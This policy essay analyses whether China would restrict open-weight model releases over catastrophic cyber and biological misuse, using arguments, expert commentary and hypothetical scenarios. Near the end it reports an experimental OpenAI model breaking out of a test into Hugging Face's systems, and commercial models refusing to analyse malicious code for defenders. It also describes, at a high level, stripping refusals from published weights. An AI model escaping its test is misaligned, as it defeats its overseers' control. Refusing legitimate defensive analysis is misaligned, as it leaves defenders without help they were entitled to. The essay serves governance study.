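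None of these controls is known to make lasting political censorship a condition of release. The draft export list sorts models by computing power, size, rank, training data and use. A model that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is no more likely to meet those criteria than one that refuses. The rules apply only when technology moves from China to another country, so an American company that removes censorship from a copy it already has is not exporting anything from China.

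The scholars' proposals leave a little more room to consider political content. Officials could decide that a model's political answers affect national security and put the model in Chen's top tier. But Chen spoke of core technology, and Huang's examples are weapons and security flaws.

As written, the harmful manipulation category in DeepSeek's policy concerns a model's power to manipulate people, and an accurate answer to a question about Tiananmen does not manipulate anyone. A committee under political pressure might still stretch the category to cover criticism of the Communist Party.

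DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, but only against its four risks. A model could meet all of DeepSeek's conditions and still be as easy for Perplexity to decensor as R1 was.

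## What tolerance of political loss implies for catastrophic misuse

For almost two years the Chinese government has let developers publish model weights that outsiders can modify to remove the political censorship. This might suggest that it will be just as relaxed about weights that could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. But some people expect it to act once the danger is great enough, or think its censorship system already gives it the means to act.

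### The argument from political tolerance

The most pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Political control is what Beijing wants most from its regulation of AI.
2. Beijing gave up that control over published weights to get the benefits of openness.
3. It cares less about catastrophic misuse than about political control.
4. A government that has given up what it wants most for the sake of openness will not give up openness for something it wants less.

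If all four premises are true, Beijing will not restrict weights to prevent catastrophic misuse. This argument is a reconstruction. Analysts have supplied some of the premises, but none seems to have drawn this conclusion.

The claim about Beijing's priorities is well supported. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes control of political content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

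It is much less clear that Beijing gave up political control. It still controls the hosted services, the platforms where people in China could share a model's answers, and the firewall. It never controlled what foreigners read, and many exported copies still keep their censorship. Cheung and Wang conclude that open weights serve Beijing's idea of security. If they are right, Beijing gained more from the releases than it gave up.

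The last premise fails even if Beijing does rank political control first, because the decision to allow a release depends on how much of each goal it puts at risk. Suppose that officials value political control at 100 points, protection against catastrophe at 50 and openness at 10. If open release reduces their political control by 2%, they lose 2 points and gain 10, so they allow it. If releasing a more capable model would reduce their protection against catastrophe by 30%, they would lose 15 points and gain 10, so they stop it. Both decisions are consistent with valuing political control twice as much as protection against catastrophe.

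Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese regulators are less concerned about catastrophic misuse than about political content. Webster, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, notes that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. But the government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers criminal use of open models. It only calls for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

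However, China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Emergency plans also cover unlikely events, and an AI security incident could be a data leak, so the listing is too weak to support the inference in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC, proposes international emergency protocols specifically for catastrophic risks, including a halt to model deployment, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

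Even a government that cared only about political stability would have a reason to prevent Chinese models from helping to cause a disaster in China. People might blame the government, which had promoted such models, and censors would have to contain the public's anger.

Officials can draw a more useful lesson about technology from the history of decensoring. Albergotti argues that if people can remove censorship so easily, they can remove other guardrails too, and that regulators should prepare for powerful models with few restrictions. The CTGT study he was reporting on did not test safety guardrails, but other research supports his argument. Perplexity's retraining of R1 gives officials good reason not to rely on a model's refusals to stop a bioterrorist.

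### How the two harms differ

The political losses Beijing has accepted differ from a catastrophe in ways that matter to a government. Cyberattacks and pathogens also differ from each other.

| | Decensored political answers | Cyberattack | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm falls | Mostly on the party's reputation abroad | On the systems the attacker chooses, in China or elsewhere | On people anywhere, if it spreads |
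| Copies of the model needed | Many, or one whose output reaches many readers | One, with a capable attacker | One, with a laboratory and someone able to use it |
| Whether the authorities can trace the user | Usually, if the user spreads the answers on a Chinese platform | Often not, especially if the attacker is abroad | Not through the weights, but perhaps through purchases of materials |
| Whether the harm can return to China | Only past the firewall and the platforms' controls | Yes, by direct attack or through malware that spreads | Yes, through travel and trade |

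Dissidents are much easier to trace than attackers because they need publicity, while an attacker needs secrecy and can run the model privately without ever showing anyone its output. Domestic surveillance keeps the political harm low, but it does little against someone who runs the model in another country.

Some of those people have reasons to attack China. In ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang mentions scammers in Myanmar who want Chinese people's personal data, and says Chinese government systems get hacked all the time.

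An attacker needs more than a copy of the weights. Most amateurs could not afford the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3, but Aqib Zakaria notes on the same podcast that an organisation or a rich criminal could. A biological attack also requires practical skill, and a careful government can monitor laboratories more easily than laptops. These obstacles make a catastrophe less likely, but one copy in the hands of a competent gang may still do Beijing more damage than a hundred thousand decensored copies in Europe.

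### The argument from official inaction

Webster draws a different conclusion from the releases so far:

1. Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights.
2. It did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.
3. Officials therefore did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk.
4. Xi says that China must have both development and security, so there should be some level of risk at which the government would step in.

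Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when security risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He thinks officials have not imposed a ban because of how they judged particular models, and that they could judge the next one differently.

It is unclear how much officials knew about the models they allowed, and neither Zakaria nor Irene Zhang has direct evidence. Zakaria doubts that Chinese regulators check models for hacking or biological capabilities at all. Zhang replies that the written rules leave out much of what happens. The CAC is probably in close contact with developers, and Zhang finds it hard to believe that officials know nothing about a model's abilities before release.

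The case that officials made a deliberate judgment is strongest for K3. The Ministry of Commerce had earlier held talks with other developers about options that went as far as barring public release, according to a July commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Moonshot uploaded K3's weights less than three weeks after those talks became public. Officials were thinking about public release by then, even if nobody had tested K3 for them. It is unclear whether they were thinking about it when R1 was released in January 2025.

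Even if Webster is right about what the government will do, its actions may not protect people. Officials may recognise an unacceptable risk only after a model has caused harm, and by then they can stop only future releases.

A published model can also become more dangerous over time. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, tells Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own. Anyone can write better software for weights that are already published. A model that officials correctly judged acceptable in July may therefore be unacceptable by the following spring, and by then they can no longer do anything about the copies.

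### What might change officials' minds

Webster thinks it unlikely that dissidents using open models would lead to a clampdown, but he takes three other possibilities more seriously.

The first is a cyber threat to China itself. His example is a Chinese open model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic used to find long-standing flaws in widely used software, including the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic gave trusted organisations access so that they could improve their defences, and later released a weaker version to the public. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China may make the same calculation as the United States and find open models too dangerous to release when they approach this level.

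Webster is less sure that one model would be enough. China is already very vulnerable to foreign espionage and sabotage, so officials may see AI as a new form of a problem they already have. Mythos also had a skilled team and Anthropic's computers behind it. A new release would make a difference only if it reached an attacker who has the skill, the hardware and the wish to attack China but has been held back by weaker models. Webster does not know whether such an attacker exists. Lily Ottinger, another ChinaTalk contributor, adds that the Chinese government has long had a system for acquiring newly discovered software flaws, so more of them might not alarm it.

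Jordan Schneider, the podcast's host, suggests that an attack would be harder to ignore if a hacker stole embarrassing government secrets and put them online, as WikiLeaks did with American ones. He recalls that foreign reporting in 2012 on elite politicians' finances changed how officials thought about letting people in China read foreign news. Beijing's concern for political control would then be the reason to restrict weights, the opposite of what the pessimistic argument predicts.

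Webster says the trigger people watch most closely is biology. He suggests that a proof of concept for a new pathogen or chemical agent could capture leaders' imaginations even if it never left the laboratory. But he thinks officials might stop short of a ban and instead tell developers to keep key information out of training data or to train stronger refusals. They might decide that this was enough for China, though refusals would be a poor choice for published weights.

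The third trigger is a disaster abroad that people blame on a Chinese model. Webster compares the damage to China's reputation with the recriminations over Covid. Ottinger guesses it would be a cyberattack that shuts down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a country such as Pakistan. China would have supplied both the reactor and the model used to attack it, in a country whose friendship it wants. Beijing could deny responsibility, since nobody in China would have carried out the attack, but the disaster would hurt its campaign to present open models as a gift to developing countries.

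### The argument from being behind

Chinese officials may also think they can wait. Webster writes that, by Silicon Valley's estimate, the leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts have told him that the Americans will probably be the first to encounter any unexpected dangers from AI systems. Beijing could then block an upcoming release, or learn from the American response and go ahead with suitable precautions.

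This works only if someone discovers the danger in an American model before a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Suppose the American model launches in January and the Chinese weights come out in July. If researchers find a serious hazard in April, Beijing has three months to act, but if they find it in October, the Chinese weights have already been public for three months. The protection therefore shrinks as Chinese companies catch up. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites estimates from July that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from an equivalent of Mythos.

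American experience may also be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse of released weights. The leading American companies offer their strongest models only as hosted services. If such a model causes no disaster, Chinese officials learn little about what would happen if anyone could download it. A country whose companies publish their best weights would probably find out first.

Trailing American models can make Chinese officials more willing to allow a release, as well as more confident that they can stop one. Ottinger thinks that if American models are already well past the level of Mythos, Beijing will decide the floodgates are open and hurry to catch up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider pattern in which the Communist Party uses technology for growth when it feels vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. That pattern concerns ideological control, so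 it may not apply to weapons and hacking. If it does, China is more likely to restrict releases once its models lead.

The Strategist also expects Beijing to be less willing to share a frontier model of unprecedented power. It cites the vagueness of Xi's praise for open source and an article in which Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called open and closed models the "two legs" of the industry. Tang linked the pair to developing the ecosystem and safeguarding national security. A government could withhold weights to protect national security while caring little about misuse.

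### The argument from the censorship system

A more hopeful argument starts from the system that the CAC built to control chatbots. In 2024 the pseudonymous author Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, suggested that if registration worked as a licensing system, it could become a formidable instrument for governing the risks of future advanced AI. The argument can be laid out like this:

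1. Chinese regulators can examine a public AI service before launch and delay it until they are satisfied.
2. They can change what they examine, and add hacking and biology to political content.
3. Developers already comply with the system.
4. China could therefore control dangerous capabilities without building a new system.

Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in the spring of 2024. A company created test accounts so that provincial officials could try its model before launch. If the officials disliked the answers, the company trained the model further and tried again, sometimes several times. One lawyer said that it was not really possible to fail, although some companies might keep repeating these steps for a long time. Scholars had disagreed about whether the process was only registration or effectively a licence, and the lawyers' accounts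 favour the second view.

Other safety rules could also use the system's structure. Compliance Week describes a process in which the government defines the evidence, the company assembles it, and the product ships after approval. Officials could add a report on cyberattack risk to the required documents. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn voluntary guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

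The government check is in the wrong place because it applies to public services, not to uploads of model weights. Officials using a test account also see the product with its service filter running. The content standard requires tests of a model's raw answers, but it doesn't require tests of a model that someone has deliberately altered.

The tests would have to change too. Every insider Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security was at the centre of the official checks. An examiner can read an answer about Taiwan and decide within a minute whether it is acceptable. To test whether a model can break into a company network, the examiner has to give it tools, a simulated network and hours to work. A biology test needs specialists who can tell useful instructions from plausible but wrong ones. A cycle of correction and resubmission also suits a hosted chatbot better than released weights,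 because the company can correct the chatbot again after launch but can't correct copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

A defender of the argument could reply that Beijing only has to extend the system. It could require developers to file before they publish weights and to submit the results of guardrail-free evaluations, which DeepSeek says it already runs. In 2024 the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considered limiting the full process to high-risk models. Limiting the process this way would also let it concentrate its experts on the few models that might be dangerous.

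Of the political content controls, control of training data would be the easiest to apply to catastrophic misuse, at least for biology. The AI Safety Governance Framework already recommends excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If the CAC made that recommendation binding and checked compliance, the effect would persist in the released weights.

Developers' attitudes make binding rules more important. In July 2026, Ottinger got the impression from conversations with Chinese AI researchers that companies will make their models exactly as safe as the law requires, because they are short of computing power. Several companies have since gone further than the law requires, but if Ottinger is right about most companies, voluntary reports would add little.

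### A cyberattack on Chinese hospitals

Suppose a criminal gang outside China downloads a Chinese model, removes its refusals and uses it to break into 40 Chinese hospitals. The hospitals cancel operations, and several patients die. Police in another country later seize one of the gang's servers and find the weights on it.

The seizure shows investigators which model the gang used, which they might never have learned otherwise. Beijing now faces the cyber threat that Webster describes, and the people harmed are in China. If the pessimistic argument is right, open releases will continue unchanged, which is hard to believe. But a permanent ban is not certain either, because officials could instead blame the hospitals' poor security, punish their managers and tell developers to make the next models worse at hacking.

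No order from Beijing to the developer would affect the gang's copy. Chinese hosting sites could delete the model, but that would only slow new users. The developer could improve its next release. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek, for example, has promised to trace the cause when a model's safety results fall below expectations and to adjust the training data or method.

The controls that could still work are outside the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends regulating how people use models and investing in resilience, alongside safeguards in the models. For the hospitals, resilience means offline backups, prompt software updates and medical devices on a separate network from the office computers. Police can pursue the gang's payments. If the gang rents its chips, the cloud company can cut it off.

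The hospitals' defenders could also use the same model. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Hall reports that those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. A ban after the hospital attack would take nothing away from the gang, but it could deny defenders the next, better model unless they got access another way.

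### A laboratory demonstration of pathogen design

Suppose instead that a university team retrains a published Chinese model and shows in a secure laboratory that the model helps people with little training design a more dangerous virus. Nobody falls ill, and the team tells the Chinese government before publishing anything.

Anthropic has acted on evidence of this kind without waiting for an accident. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53 in the company's trials on acquiring biological weapons, which was enough for Anthropic to activate stricter protection. Anthropic could apply that protection to every copy in use because it hosts the model, whereas the Chinese developer could do so only for its own app and API.

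Beijing would have more time to respond than after the hospital attack, and probably less public pressure. Some officials would doubt that success in a controlled trial showed much about what a terrorist working alone could do. Others would remember Covid and take the risk more seriously. Webster's suggestion that they might settle for data filtering seems plausible here, since it would let them respond to the danger without ending open releases.

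Filtering the training data would work for the next model if the developer had not yet finished its main training run. Otherwise, the safest choice would be to withhold the weights and offer the model only as a filtered service. For copies already in circulation, the useful controls would be on the physical steps. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and laboratories can restrict access to equipment and dangerous samples. The university team should also keep its retraining data and method secret, because they would help anyone who already has the weights.

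The World Internet Conference's proposed emergency protocols would only partly help, because halting deployment would not affect copies that had already been downloaded. If the team had tested the model before its release, Beijing could have prevented the problem by keeping the weights private.

### A top-ranked model before release

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a model that ranks second in the world and is as good at hacking as the leading closed models. It wants to publish the weights in two weeks. No Chinese model has yet caused a disaster.

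All the preventive controls are still available. The company can test the model without filters, retrain it to see what an attacker could achieve, or keep the weights private. The ministries can order it to wait. But nobody has died, and the company's investors and the state media are looking forward to the release. If the pessimistic argument is right, the company will publish. Webster's argument leads to no clear prediction, because nobody knows where officials would draw the line. Under the draft export rules, the company would probably get an automatic licence.

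The first safeguard would therefore probably be the company's own restraint, which Moonshot and Tencent have both shown recently. In October 2026 Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In November Tencent limited the cybersecurity training of its model Hy4 to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that Tencent's own tests found no sign of increased hacking risk or substantial help with harmful biology. Tencent planned to publish the weights later, with a safety report.

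These companies acted before any law required them to, which counts against the view that Chinese developers will publish anything they can build. However, a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Moonshot's stated aim is also only that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model slightly weaker than the best closed one could meet that condition and still be the most dangerous hacking tool available to download.

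ChinaTalk's contributors describe three ways the government might handle such a model. It could let the release go ahead as usual. It could give trusted Chinese companies and agencies early access to repair their systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and allow a public release later. Or it could take the model for its own use and let the company publish only a weakened version. Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each gave the third option a 15% chance.

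Early access for defenders looks like the best compromise, since it reduces the harm from an eventual release without giving up openness. Z.ai did something similar on a small scale when it held back GLM-5.3. Making it routine would be difficult because the developer would have to share its best technology with rivals, many of which train competing models. Ottinger also worries that no official would want to take responsibility for approving the release, so the evaluation might never end. The developer would lose revenue every week it waited, and Zakaria points out that it has only a short time to earn money from one model before it has to ship the next.
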